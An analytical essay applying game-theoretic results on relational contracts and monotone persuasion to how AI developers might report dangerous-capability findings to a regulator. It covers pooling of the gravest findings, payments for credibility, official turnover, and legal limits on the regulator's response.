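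The reward must also grow with the severity of the finding. Faster review for every developer that files a report would encourage filing, but it would give developers no reason to report honestly. The overseer would therefore have to give her biggest favours to the companies with the most dangerous models, which might be hard to defend in public.

Finally, the overseer must lose less by giving the reward than by withholding it. This is easiest if the developer gains more from a favour than she gives up to provide it. If she gave up only half of what the developer gained from each reward in Case A, she would keep 0.128 per period instead of 0.031, and the required δ would fall from 0.96 to 0.78. If she gave up nothing, the required δ would be 0.42.

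Faster review of the developer's next product might qualify, because a few extra weeks of staff time could save a company months of lost sales. But if the agency speeds up the review by checking less carefully, the resulting harm may far outweigh the expense of the staff time. If the government instead gives the developer preference in procurement, it loses whatever it would have gained by choosing a better or cheaper supplier.

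A legislature could help by making the rewards compulsory. A court could enforce a reward that depends only on which report the developer filed, so only the overseer's restraint would still depend on her goodwill. Compulsory rewards would lower the required δ in Case A from 0.96 to 0.84, provided that they stopped if honest reporting broke down. Otherwise a developer could claim the most serious finding every time and collect the largest reward.

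Neither cheaper rewards nor a statute would make the scheme work in Case B. Even if the rewards cost the overseer nothing, she would lose more by limiting herself to the joint-best response than she would gain from honest reports.

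## When is it best to report the gravest findings as one category?

An overseer who must pay for honest reports can save money by accepting vague ones. This reason for vagueness disappears if the developer can pay to be believed, because its payments can support exact reports as well as broad ones. Exact reports let the overseer fit her response to each finding, but Kolotilin and Li show that broader reports are sometimes better. They can keep her from responding too strictly, which the agreement may be unable to prevent if she knows exactly how dangerous a model is.

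### Choosing how much the overseer learns

Economists call the study of such choices Bayesian persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. If the prosecutor's investigations always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can raise this to 60% by designing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. She knows how the investigation works, but she would do no better by ignoring its results.

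The prosecutor in this example has to report whatever the investigation finds. Nobody can enforce this requirement on a developer, but the payments described earlier have the same effect.

The developer and overseer would choose the set of reports that maximises their joint payoff, since they can share any gain through the upfront payment. But each report must cover an unbroken range of findings. A report that meant "either harmless or extremely dangerous" would lead to a milder response for the gravest models than for some less dangerous ones, and no payment could then keep the developer honest. Economists call the problem of choosing reports under this restriction monotone persuasion. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *On Monotone Persuasion*, compare the restriction to one on exam grades. If worse students could get better grades, the grading would look unfair and students would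 have a reason to underperform.

Kolotilin and Li's Proposition 2 states that the best agreement solves a monotone persuasion problem, which takes two steps:

1. For each report that the developer might send, find the response that is best for the pair among those the overseer would actually keep to.
2. Given those responses, divide the findings into reports so that the expected joint payoff is as high as possible.

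### The limits of the overseer's restraint

The overseer's temptation, which is her stake λ times half the squared distance between the agreed response and the one she prefers, must not exceed L, the discounted value of the relationship. She will therefore accept a distance of up to

**leeway = √(2L/λ).**

Kolotilin and Li print this formula without the 2, which does not match the payoffs they assume. Their version would be correct if the payoffs lacked the factor of one half, as in a lobbying example in the working-paper version. The slip does not affect their results, which depend only on the leeway, but it does affect numerical calculations. In Case B, where the overseer's stake is 0.25, a relationship worth 0.32 gives her a leeway of 1.6, whereas the printed formula would give 1.13.

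The rest of this example uses Case B with a leeway of 1.6. For a finding θ, the overseer prefers a response of 3θ and the joint-best response is θ, so the two responses are 2θ apart. For findings up to 0.8, this gap is within her leeway and she will keep to the joint-best response. Findings above 0.8 are high-conflict, meaning that the joint-best response lies outside her leeway. If she learns such a finding exactly, the mildest response she will keep to is 3θ − 1.6. That is 1.1 for a finding of 0.9 and 1.4 for the gravest finding, compared with joint-best responses of 0.9 and 1.

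Economists say that a report pools findings when it groups them into one category. Kolotilin and Li show in Corollary 2 that pooling can help only if the group includes some high-conflict findings. Suppose the developer pooled all findings from 0.3 to 0.5. The overseer would have kept to the joint-best response for each of those findings even without pooling, so the pair would lose accuracy and gain nothing.

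### Why a broader report can help

Suppose the developer reports every finding above 0.8 as "above 0.8". These findings average 0.9, so the overseer would like a response of 2.7 but will keep to 1.1. If the developer had reported each finding exactly, the overseer's responses would have ranged from 0.8 to 1.4 and also averaged 1.1.

Pooling the gravest findings does not make the overseer milder on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that however someone divides up the information, a rational listener's beliefs must average out to what she believed at the start. In the running example, the overseer's response to a high-conflict report rises in a straight line with the average finding it covers, so pooling doesn't change her average response either.

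Pooling changes how steeply the response rises with severity. The joint-best response rises by 1 for each unit of severity. With exact reports, the response rises by 3, which is too steep by 2. With a single report it does not rise at all, which is too flat by only 1, so the pooled response follows the joint-best one more closely.

The joint loss measures how much this matters. It is the joint payoff that the pair misses by not getting the joint-best response, and here it equals half the squared distance between the two responses. Averaged over a range of high-conflict findings, it is

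**average loss = ½ × [(average gap)² + (slope gap)² × variance of the findings].**

Between 0.8 and 1, the average gap is 0.2 whether or not the developer pools, and the variance is about 0.0033. Replacing exact reports with one report lowers the slope gap from 2 to 1 and the average loss from 0.027 to 0.022.

The same comparison works for any slopes. Exact reports make the response too steep by the overseer's slope minus the joint-best slope. Pooling makes it too flat by the joint-best slope. Pooling is therefore better if the overseer's preferred response rises with severity more than twice as fast as the joint-best response. Kolotilin and Li call such a decision maker highly responsive. Their Corollary 3 states that, with quadratic payoffs, some pooling is best if and only if

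- some findings are high-conflict, and
- the overseer is highly responsive.

We can also see this by plotting the joint payoff against the average finding that a report covers. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that revealing everything is best if such a curve bends upwards throughout, and revealing nothing is best if it bends downwards throughout. In Case B the curve bends upwards below 0.8 and downwards above it. In Case A, where the overseer is not highly responsive, it bends upwards everywhere.

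The size of the disagreement matters only because it determines which findings are high-conflict. If the overseer always wanted a response stricter by the same amount, her preferred response and the joint-best one would rise equally fast, and exact reports would be best however large the gap. Without payments, by contrast, even a small gap rules out exact reports.

Kolotilin and Li contrast two examples. In the first, a politician wants whatever gun control policy is most popular, while an advocate wants looser rules almost regardless of public opinion. Because the politician responds strongly to public opinion, the advocate should be vague about it when loosening the rules would be most unpopular. In the second, a film studio knows which kind of film would make the most money, but the director, who decides which kind to make, cares little about profit. The studio should tell the director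 everything, however much they disagree, because he will not overreact.

Kamenica and Gentzkow had already found a similar factor of two. In their example, a lobbyist can commission a study of which policy is best for society, and a politician will adopt whatever policy the study supports. The lobbyist should commission a study that reveals everything if his preferred policy moves more than half as fast as the socially best one, and no study if it moves less than half as fast. He considers only his own payoff, whereas the developer and overseer consider their joint payoff.

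The test is this simple only because quadratic payoffs make the overseer respond to the average finding in a category. For other payoffs, Kolotilin and Li give a condition under which some pooling is best (Proposition 3), but that condition also depends on how the responses and payoffs curve. *Persuasion and Matching* describes this general case as far less well understood. This matters for AI because an overseer may think underreacting to a catastrophic capability is much worse than overreacting to a lesser one. She would then treat "above 0.8" as worse than its average suggests, and pooling would restrain her less.

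### How large the developer's stake must be

Whether an overseer is highly responsive depends partly on the stakes, because they determine how closely the joint-best response follows her own preference. If her stake is at least one half, her preference alone makes the joint-best response rise at least half as fast as she wants, and the developer's preference makes it rise a little faster. She therefore cannot be highly responsive, so pooling requires the developer's stake to be greater than one half.

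That is not sufficient, because the developer's preferred response must also be flat enough. Let k be the slope of the developer's preferred response divided by the slope of the overseer's. The full condition is

**developer's stake × (1 − k) > ½.**

In the working-paper version of their article, Kolotilin and Li derive an equivalent condition for a lobbyist, who should withhold information only if he is powerful and also strongly favours a particular policy whatever the facts are.

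In the running example k is 1/9, so pooling requires the developer's stake to exceed 0.5625. Case B meets this condition (0.75 × 8/9 = 0.67), but Case A does not (0.25 × 8/9 = 0.22). In Case A the developer should therefore report every finding exactly, however impatient the overseer is. Even if δ = 0 and the overseer does as she likes, exact reports leave the pair better off than no information would, as calculated earlier. In Case B exact reports are worse than no information, with a joint payoff of −0.5 rather than −0.375.

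If k is one half or more, pooling the gravest findings is never best, whatever the stakes. A developer that wants much stricter treatment for its more dangerous models should therefore report its gravest findings exactly, even if it wants milder treatment than the overseer does.

A stake above one half means that the developer loses more than the overseer when the response moves equally far from what each prefers. This could easily be true when a company's main product is at issue and the regulator has little of her own to lose. It is less likely if the overseer gives full weight to the deaths that a misused model could cause. The case for pooling is thus weakest when the overseer gives the danger the most weight relative to the developer's losses.

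### Pooling the gravest findings

Kolotilin and Li work out how an informed party should report to a decision maker who always wants less than the joint-best decision. If she is highly responsive, her preference is furthest from the joint-best decision when the finding is low. In this case, the informed party should report all findings below some cutoff as one category and report the rest exactly (Proposition 4).

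An AI overseer wants more strictness than is best for the pair, so the result is reversed. The mathematics stays the same if the two sides measure a model's safety instead of its danger, and the leniency of the response instead of its strictness. On those scales, the overseer always wants too little leniency, and the least safe models are at the bottom. Pooling the lowest findings on the safety scale therefore means reporting the gravest findings as one category.

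Kolotilin and colleagues call this pattern upper censorship. They show that it remains the best monotone rule if severity comes in a limited number of grades, as it might in a company's internal classification of risks.

In Case B with a leeway of 1.6, the developer should report a finding exactly if it is no higher than about 0.65, and otherwise say only that it is "above 0.65". For example, it might report that a model could seriously help someone make a pathogen, without saying whether it could help a novice or only a trained biologist. The report is true, and both sides agreed in advance that it would be this vague.

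The cutoff is well below 0.8, so the category includes many findings for which the overseer would have kept to the joint-best response. Kolotilin and Li call this over-pooling. To see why it helps, suppose the cutoff is 0.8 and the developer widens the category by a small amount ε. Findings just below 0.8 then get a response of 1.1 instead of 0.8, and the pair loses 0.045ε. But the average finding in the category falls by ε/2, and the response to all of them falls three times as much, by 1.5ε. Because that response was too strict by 0.2 on average, the pair gains 0.06ε. Widening the category remains worthwhile until the cutoff reaches about 0.65, where the gain and the loss are equal.

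The table compares the three ways of reporting. The losses are averages over all findings from 0 to 1.

| Way of reporting | Response to a finding of 0.7 | Response to the gravest finding | Expected joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every finding exactly | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.0053 |
| One category above 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.0043 |
| One category above 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.0022 |

The best rule removes more than half of the loss, but the gain of 0.003 is small next to the joint payoff of about 0.167 when every response is joint-best. Two parties with this much leeway might reasonably decide that the gain is not worth the trouble of negotiating a cutoff.

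The rule also makes the response to the gravest finding milder than the joint-best response of 1, and far milder than the overseer's preferred 3. The pair accepts this because the same category prevents overreactions to other findings. The public might object, because the joint payoff may not fully count the public's losses. Kolotilin and Li's working-paper version gives the example of the tobacco lobby, which tried to soften regulation by concealing evidence that cigarettes caused lung cancer.

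Payments keep the developer honest about the category, just as they do for exact reports. In this example, a developer pays about 0.20 when it reports that its model is harmless. The payment falls to 0.09 for a finding just below 0.65, and to zero for "above 0.65". At the cutoff, the developer saves 0.09 by sending the graver report but loses 0.09 because the response jumps from 0.65 to 0.87, so it has no reason to misreport in either direction. If it reported every finding exactly, it would have to pay 0.52 to be believed about a harmless model. Pooling therefore also helps a developer that can pay only a limited amount.

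### More patience means more exact reports

When the two sides value the future more, the overseer has more leeway, so fewer findings are high-conflict and the pooled category shrinks. Kolotilin and Li prove this in Corollary 4. The next table shows the effect in Case B. The values of δ assume that a breach ends informative reporting for good.

| Leeway | δ | High-conflict findings | Pooled findings | Expected loss, exact reports | Expected loss, best reports |
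|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.48 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.37 | above 0.80 | above 0.65 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | above 0.60 | above 0.29 | 0.043 | 0.018 |
| 0.87 | 0.16 | above 0.43 | all | 0.122 | 0.051 |
| 0 | 0 | all above 0 | all | 0.667 | 0.542 |

Once the leeway falls below about 0.87, the developer should pool all the findings into one category, which tells the overseer nothing, even though she would still keep to the joint-best response for more than two-fifths of them. The gain from pooling is also much larger than with a leeway of 1.6, so vagueness is most valuable when the relationship is weak.

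As the high-conflict range widens, the pooled range stays about 1.76 times as wide until it covers every finding. Kolotilin and Li's working-paper version gives a formula for this factor when every finding is equally likely. The factor depends only on how fast the overseer's preferred response rises with severity compared with the joint-best response. It is close to 1 if she only just counts as highly responsive, and it approaches 2 as she becomes extremely responsive. When the overseer responds less strongly to severity, it is therefore best to pool fewer findings, or none.

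Patience helps only if the developer can see what the overseer decides. Kolotilin and Li note that if the developer never learned the decision, and the overseer never learned the finding, the overseer would always choose the response she preferred. The developer should then report everything exactly in Case A and nothing in Case B, however long the relationship lasts. An overseer who acts in secret, for instance by warning government agencies not to buy a model, would therefore weaken the agreement.

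### Pooling at both ends

So far the overseer has always wanted a stricter response than the joint-best one, but she might want a milder one for the safest models. Suppose an established company wants fairly strict treatment of every model, including its own, because it can bear the burden more easily than its competitors. It prefers a response of 4/3 + θ/3, while the overseer still prefers 3θ and the stakes are those of Case B. The joint-best response is then 1 + θ. The overseer agrees with it when the finding is 0.5, wants a stricter response when the finding is higher, and wants a milder one when it is lower.

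The high-conflict findings can now lie at both ends of the scale. With a leeway of 0.7, they are the findings below 0.15 and above 0.85. The developer should pool everything below about 0.26 into one report and everything above about 0.74 into another, and report the findings in between exactly. The lower category stops the overseer from being too lenient with the safest models, and the upper one stops her from being too strict with the most dangerous.

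As the leeway shrinks, the two categories widen until they meet at 0.5, when the leeway is about 0.43. The developer then reports only whether the finding is above or below 0.5. This remains the best rule until the leeway falls to 0.25, when the two categories abruptly merge into one. The overseer's response then changes from about 1 for the lower report and 2 for the upper one to 1.5 for every model.

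Kolotilin and Li trace the sudden change to the rule that each report must cover an unbroken range. Kolotilin and colleagues show that when this rule binds, the developer and overseer together would do better if a report could combine separate ranges, or if the developer chose which report to send partly at random. A developer whose honesty depends on payments can do neither. If the leeway is close to the point of merger and either side becomes even slightly less patient, it would be best for the developer to stop telling the overseer anything.

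## Does the case for pooling survive when the overseer responds only partly?

Pooling the gravest findings helps only because an overseer who knew them exactly would respond too steeply. A real overseer might respond less steeply because she cares less about severity, finds it hard to change an existing decision, or lacks the staff or legal power to act on some reports. The law may also limit her to either allowing or stopping a model, or may cap how strict she can be.

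The best way to report depends on why the overseer responds only partly. Kolotilin and Li's published theorem covers only an overseer who cares less about severity. The results for the other cases extend their model to new versions of the running example and are not in their article.

### An overseer who cares less about severity

If the overseer's preferred response rises less than twice as fast as the response that is best for both sides together, exact reports are best no matter how much the two sides disagree. This is why the film studio should be frank with its director, who cares little about profit, while the gun advocate should sometimes be vague with the politician, who cares only about votes. Kolotilin and Li give the director Akira Kurosawa and Toho Studios as a real example of the first case.

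An AI overseer could resemble the director. Suppose she distrusts every new model and wants a response of 2 + 0.8θ, while the developer still wants θ/3 and the stakes are those of Case B. The joint-best response is then 0.5 + 0.45θ. Her preferred response is at least 1.5 stricter than that for every finding, but it rises only about 1.8 times as fast. If δ = 0, the average joint loss is 1.408 with exact reports and 1.411 with no information. The average disagreement accounts for 1.403 of each figure, and no way of reporting can reduce that part, so exact reports improve only the small remainder.

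In a working-paper version, Kolotilin and Li describe an even less responsive decision maker, an employee who bears the whole burden of his effort but receives only part of what it produces. He works less than would be best for him and his employer together, and the shortfall is largest when effort is most valuable. The employer should still tell him exactly how valuable his effort is, because he reacts too weakly to the news. A regulator might be in a similar position if its agency pays for every investigation while others get most of the benefit.

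An overseer can care much less about severity and still be highly responsive, because the test compares her preferred response with the joint-best response, which partly reflects her wishes. Suppose she wants 1.5θ instead of 3θ in Case B. The joint-best response then rises by 0.625 per unit of severity instead of 1, so hers still rises 2.4 times as fast. Pooling would remain useful in principle until her slope fell to 1, a third of its original value. In practice it might stop being useful sooner, because the two sides also disagree less. When she wants 1.5θ, her preferred response differs from the joint-best response by at most 0.875, and any leeway above that makes pooling unnecessary.

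Under the best rule, the developer pools every high-conflict finding when the ratio of the slopes is just above 2 and none when it is just below. Choosing the wrong rule near 2 does little harm, because exact reports make the response too steep by about as much as pooling makes it too flat. An appendix to the working paper shows that over-pooling also shrinks to nothing as the ratio falls to 2, even when some findings are more likely than others.

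### When changing course is costly

An overseer may care a great deal about severity but find it hard to change her mind in public. She may have to consult lawyers, explain a reversal or retrain inspectors, and large changes may be disproportionately difficult. Suppose that moving from a default response d₀ to a response d costs her

(c/2) × (d − d₀)²,

where c measures how costly change is.

The response she prefers is now a weighted average of the one she would otherwise want, with weight λ (her stake), and the default, with weight c. In the running example it is (3λθ + cd₀)/(λ + c), so its slope falls from 3 to 3λ/(λ + c). Her cost also counts in the joint payoff, so the joint-best response moves towards the default too. The default has less relative weight there, because c is set against a combined stake of 1 instead of λ, and the slope is divided by 1 + c.

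Let r be the ratio of the two slopes before the cost. Pooling can help only if

**rλ(1 + c)/(λ + c) > 2.**

In Case B, where r is 3 and λ is 0.25, this requires c to be less than 0.2. At c = 0.2, the slope of her preferred response falls from 3 to 1.67, while the slope of the joint-best response falls only from 1 to 0.83. The cost affects her more because she has little else at stake.

The table shows how the best rule changes in Case B if the default is 1.5, the response she would choose without information. The value of the relationship stays at 0.32, which gave her a leeway of 1.6 when she had no cost of changing course.

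| Cost of change, c | Slope of her preferred response | Slope of joint-best response | Ratio | High-conflict findings | Pooled findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 | above 0.80 | above 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 2.14 | 0.91 | 2.4 | above 0.86 | above 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.9 | above 0.97 | none |

With a cost of 0.25, the overseer would still break the agreement if it required the jointly best response to the most serious findings. The developer should report those findings exactly anyway, and the two should accept a response somewhat stricter than the jointly best one.

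The case for pooling fails if the cost c is high enough, whatever the stakes. As c grows, the ratio falls towards rλ, which is less than 1 whenever the developer also wants graver models restricted more. The default is not part of the slope test, although it helps determine which findings are high-conflict.

The conclusion reverses if the developer bears the cost of change. A company that built its products around the current restrictions, for example, might lose from any change to them. The joint-best response then rises more slowly while the overseer's preferred response stays as steep, so the ratio becomes r(1 + c). In Case A the ratio starts at about 1.29 and passes 2 once c exceeds about 0.56. Pooling can then be best even though the overseer has three-quarters of the original stake. Whether slow-moving regulation favours exact reports therefore depends on who bears the cost of change.

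These formulas assume that small changes take little effort. If every change, however small, first required something like a hearing, the overseer would ignore minor news and then react suddenly, which is closer to a choice between two options.

### When the overseer can act only some of the time

An agency may want to respond fully but be unable to. It may have no staff free that month, or the model may fall outside its legal powers. Suppose the overseer can act on a report with probability q, and before she decides, she learns whether she can. If she cannot act, the model gets some default response that does not depend on the report.

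When the overseer can act, she and the developer each have the same preferences as before, so the slope test is unchanged. In Case A the developer should report everything exactly, whatever q is. In Case B the overseer is still highly responsive, and pooling still helps if some findings are high-conflict.

But the relationship is worth less to the pair, because honest reports make a difference only in the periods when the overseer can act. Her temptation when she can act is as large as ever, while the future gains that restrain her shrink in proportion to q. Since leeway depends on the square root of the relationship's value, it becomes

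**new leeway = old leeway × √q.**

In Case B with a leeway of 1.6, halving q from 1 to 0.5 reduces the leeway to about 1.13. The high-conflict findings then begin at about 0.57 instead of 0.80, and the share of findings the developer should pool rises from 35% to about 77%. This calculation holds fixed the value of honest reporting when the overseer can act. That value actually falls slightly, because the reports are coarser and her responses less accurate, and allowing for this raises the pooled share to about 79%. Once q falls to about 0.3, the developer should pool everything, which leaves the overseer with no information.

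An overseer who often cannot act should therefore receive vaguer reports, while one who finds change burdensome should receive more exact ones. An outsider who saw only how rarely they imposed new restrictions might think them equally passive.

If the developer does not know whether the overseer can act when it reports, a false report lets it avoid restrictions only with probability q. The payment needed to deter any given lie therefore falls in the same proportion.

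The result also depends on when the overseer learns that she cannot act. Suppose she announces a decision, and a court or minister then lets it take effect with probability q. She gains from breaking her promise only if the decision takes effect, so her temptation to break it and the value of the relationship fall by the same proportion. Her leeway therefore stays at 1.6, and the developer should pool the same 35% of findings as before, as long as it can see what she decided even when the decision is blocked.

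The overseer's decisions might also take effect imprecisely, for instance if inspectors apply a rule more or less strictly than she intended. In their working paper, Kolotilin and Li consider a case where the other side sees only an outcome, which equals the decision maker's choice plus random noise. They show that their results still hold under some technical conditions on the noise. The decision maker pays a penalty if the outcome falls on the wrong side of a cutoff, and the prospect of the penalty keeps her choice within some distance of the one she prefers. An AI overseer would pay the penalty if the restrictions turned out stricter than the cutoff, which would sometimes happen by bad luck even though she had kept her promise.

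### When the only choice is to allow or stop

Some overseers cannot choose a degree of strictness. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three American proposals that would let the government block dangerous AI models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If approval came without conditions, the overseer could only approve or block a release.

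Kolotilin and Li's comparison of slopes does not apply here, because they assume that the decision can vary continuously and that each side has a single most preferred level. A new example shows what changes. Suppose every finding from 0 to 1 is still equally likely, and that stopping a model instead of allowing it changes the two payoffs as follows:

- the overseer's by θ − 0.3
- the developer's by 0.5θ − 0.6
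- the joint payoff by 1.5θ − 0.9

The overseer wants to stop any model with a finding above 0.3. The developer never wants its model stopped, but minds less the more dangerous the model is. Stopping is best for the two together only when the finding is above 0.6.

They disagree about findings between 0.3 and 0.6. If the agreement calls for the overseer to allow these models and she knows the exact finding, her temptation to break it is θ − 0.3. This grows to 0.3 just below a finding of 0.6 and then vanishes, because above 0.6 the agreement calls for her to stop the model and she wants to. She therefore gains nothing by breaking her promise after the gravest finding, which is when she was most likely to break it in the main example.

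The developer should therefore pool the milder findings by reporting everything below 0.6 only as "below 0.6". These findings average 0.3, which leaves the overseer exactly indifferent between allowing and stopping the model. She can then keep the agreement even if δ = 0, because she has no temptation to break it. Exact reports would require the discounted value of the relationship to be at least 0.3, which means a δ of about 0.53 if a breach ended informative reporting for good.

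With δ = 0, the ways of reporting have very different results:

| Way of reporting | Models the overseer stops | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No information | all | −0.15 |
| Every finding exactly | above 0.3 | 0.05 |
| "Below 0.6", and anything above 0.6 exactly | above 0.6 | 0.12 |

More detail about findings above 0.6 would not change the overseer's decision, since it stops all models with such findings. The developer could say exactly how much its model would help someone make a pathogen without making the overseer harder to restrain. This detail might also be useful for preparing defences, for example.

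The developer pays a fee of 0.3 to report "below 0.6" and nothing to report a more dangerous finding. At a finding of exactly 0.6, it would lose 0.3 if the model were stopped, so it is indifferent between the two reports. It would lose more from a stop if the model were safer, so it would pay the fee, and less if the model were more dangerous, so it would not. A single fee is enough because the overseer has only two decisions to choose from. She gains from the reports only because of the fee. Without the fee, the reports would leave her no better off than stopping every model, because she is indifferent between stopping and allowing the ones she now allows.

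The overseer would be harder to satisfy if she wanted to stop models above 0.2. The joint-best cutoff would then be about 0.53, and the average finding below it about 0.27. Her temptation would be 0.07 with the pooled report, whereas with exact reports it would reach 0.33 just below the cutoff. Pooling would still help a lot, lowering the δ she needs from 0.61 to about 0.24, but she would need some stake in the future.

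The vague category includes harmless models, whose developers have a reason to want a separate category for them. But if the developer in the original example reported findings below 0.2 separately, the remaining models below 0.6 would have an average finding of 0.4. The overseer would gain 0.1 by stopping them and might break her promise. Including the safest models makes it easier for her to tolerate the moderately dangerous ones, so the developer and overseer together lose something when the safest models are reported separately. The public might reasonably dislike this arrangement, because it allows the release of models that the overseer would have stopped if she had known the exact findings.

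### A legal ceiling on strictness

Many legal powers fall between these extremes. For example, an overseer might be able to choose any delay up to six months. Such a ceiling directly limits her reaction to the gravest findings, which is otherwise the purpose of pooling.

In Case B, suppose the law forbids any response above 1.2. The ceiling still allows the joint-best response, which never exceeds 1. But for every finding above 0.4, the overseer would prefer a response above 1.2, so her best allowed response is 1.2. Her temptation to abandon the joint-best response is now greatest, at 0.144, for a finding of 0.72. It falls to 0.095 for the gravest finding, compared with 0.5 without the ceiling.

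Exact reports with joint-best responses therefore require a δ of only about 0.33, compared with 0.48 without the ceiling. The 0.33 figure accounts for the ceiling also making the relationship less valuable, since it limits an uninformed overseer's response to 1.2 instead of 1.5. At a δ of 0.37, which gave her a leeway of 1.6 in the original example, the developer should pool everything above 0.65 without the ceiling and nothing with it.

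A weaker relationship leaves some high-conflict findings even with the ceiling. Kolotilin and Li's Proposition 3 offers a way to think about them. It tests whether pooling a small range of findings around a high-conflict one would help. With the payoffs of Case B it says that pooling helps if

**(2 × joint-best slope − response slope) + (joint-best response − response) × (response curvature ÷ response slope) < 0.**

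Here "response" means the response closest to the joint best among those the overseer will keep to when she knows the finding. Its curvature is how fast its slope changes with severity. The part in the first brackets is the familiar comparison of slopes. The rest appears because pooling can also change the average response. If the response rises by less and less as findings get more severe, the response to an average finding is stricter than the average of the responses to exact findings. Pooling then makes the overseer stricter on average, which is harmful if she is already too strict.

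Without a ceiling, the response slope at a high-conflict finding is 3 and the curvature is zero, so the sum is −1 and pooling helps. Now suppose the ceiling is 1.2 and δ is about 0.16, which makes the relationship worth 0.05. After the gravest finding, the overseer will keep to a response of 1.09, slightly above the joint-best response of 1. Because this response is close to the ceiling, it rises by only 0.17 per unit of severity, and its curvature is −0.52. The two parts of the sum are then 1.83 and 0.28. Both are positive, so the developer should report the gravest findings exactly, even though they are still high-conflict.

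The proof of Proposition 3 assumes that the overseer's preferred response is one she could have made either stricter or milder. An overseer at a legal ceiling could not have made it stricter, so the proposition does not strictly cover her. In this example a direct calculation is possible, because she still reacts only to the average finding in each category. It gives a best rule with three parts:

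- report findings below about 0.12 exactly
- pool those between about 0.12 and 0.57
- report those above 0.57 exactly

At the same δ without a ceiling, the developer should tell the overseer nothing. The ceiling thus changes which findings the developer should keep vague, and it lets the overseer learn most about the most dangerous models.

With this ceiling, pooling helps only when δ falls below about 0.29. Between 0.29 and 0.33, some findings are high-conflict, but the overseer's response to them rises less than twice as fast as the joint-best response, so exact reports are still best.

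Other examples could turn out differently, and results about unrestricted overseers can give the wrong answer here. Kolotilin and Li cite a 2015 result by Jehiel that full disclosure is not best if two different findings lead the decision maker to prefer the same decision. Under a ceiling, all sufficiently grave findings lead to the same decision, yet in Case A with δ = 0, exact reports are still at least as good as any alternative, whatever the ceiling.

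The level of the ceiling matters more than its effect on reporting. If the law allowed no response above 0.8 in Case B, the overseer would have no reason to break her promise after a finding above 0.8, because she would prefer the legal maximum and would also have agreed to it. But the pair would want a response of up to 1 for those models, and the public might want a far stricter one. A legislature that cannot foresee how dangerous models will become may therefore consider vague reports safer than a low ceiling.

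The table compares the cases. Where pooling is useful, it assumes that the relationship is too weak to secure joint-best responses to exact reports.

| Why the overseer responds only partly | When pooling is best | What to pool | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferred response rises less than twice as fast as the joint-best one | Never | Nothing | Published theorem |
| Changing course is costly to her | Only if the cost is low (c below 0.2 in Case B) | The gravest findings, but fewer as the cost rises | Extension |
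| She can act only with probability q, and knows when she can | Whenever she is highly responsive | The gravest findings, and more as q falls | Extension |
| She can only allow or stop a model | In the example, if δ is below 0.53 | Findings below the joint-best cutoff for stopping | Extension, one example |
| The law caps her response | In Case B with a ceiling of 1.2, if δ is below about 0.29 | Middling findings in the example with δ = 0.16 | Extension, one example |

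## How long must the relationship last, and what if officials change?

The discount factors calculated so far assume that the same developer and overseer deal with each other indefinitely under unchanging conditions. In practice, officials leave, companies fail, some models matter far more than others, and each new model usually has the abilities of the previous one.

### Turnover

Suppose the agreement has a probability p of lapsing in each period, for example because the overseer leaves and her successor ignores it. A future gain then counts only if the agreement lasts long enough to deliver it, so the effective discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − p). *Relational Incentive Contracts with Persistent Private Information* (Malcomson, 2015) makes the same adjustment, and reduces the discount factor further if a breach might go unnoticed.

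With δ = 0.98 and p = 0.05, the effective discount factor is 0.93. In Case A, this is far more than the 0.37 required when the developer can pay, but less than the 0.96 required when only the overseer pays. The agreement can therefore withstand up to a 62% chance of lapsing each period if the developer can pay, but only about a 2% chance if only the overseer pays. If the developer reports every quarter, the 2% limit means officials must stay for about twelve years on average.

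More frequent reports would help, because fewer officials leave between reports. Suppose officials stay for four years on average and δ is 0.98 per quarter. The effective discount factor is then about 0.69 with annual reports, 0.92 with quarterly reports and 0.97 with monthly ones. But monthly reports help this much only if each contains a new finding that matters as much as one in a quarterly report would.

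A written record of past promises could also help, even if no court would enforce them, because a successor would know which promises she was expected to keep. It would do less to restrain a departing official, unless she cares what happens to her agency afterwards.

### A known leaving date

An official with a fixed term knows which report will be her last. She has no future relationship to protect after it, so she will respond as she likes. One might expect the agreement to unravel, since she would also have nothing to lose in the period before, or in the one before that.

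In Case A, cooperation does not unravel if the developer can pay. Its payments make exact reports believable even in the last period, when they are worth 0.21 to the pair although the overseer shows no restraint. She therefore stands to lose up to 0.21 if she breaks her word in the period before. The most she can gain by breaking it is 0.167, so she will keep to the joint-best responses until the last report she receives if δ is at least 0.80.

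In Case B, exact reports without restraint are worse for the pair than no information. If the developer can always stay silent, there is nothing to lose in the last period, so the agreement unravels. It also unravels in Case A if only the overseer can pay, because she would not pay a reward after the last report. A fixed term can therefore do more damage than a small chance of leaving at any time.

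A new official brings a different problem, because the developer does not know how much she values the relationship. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies a principal who privately knows how well she could do elsewhere. If she has the bargaining power, she wants to understate her alternatives, get the other side to trust her promises, and then break them. An official who secretly plans to leave soon would likewise want to seem committed.

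### Exceptional stakes

Some AI models matter much more than others. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies a similar problem among firms that tacitly agree to keep prices high. A firm often gains more by undercutting the others when demand is high. The best agreement therefore lets prices fall somewhat during booms, which lowers profits but reduces the temptation to cheat.

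The evidence for this pattern is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found it consistent with the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little sign of price wars in concentrated manufacturing industries in either booms or recessions, although prices in industries with high profit margins moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere.

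Suppose both sides know that today's model matters k times as much as usual, and that such models are rare. The overseer's temptation to break her word is then k times as large, but the future she would lose by breaking it is worth no more than before. In Case A, with an effective discount factor of 0.93, she will keep to the joint-best response after any finding if k is at most about 23. If k is 100, she would need an effective discount factor of 0.98.

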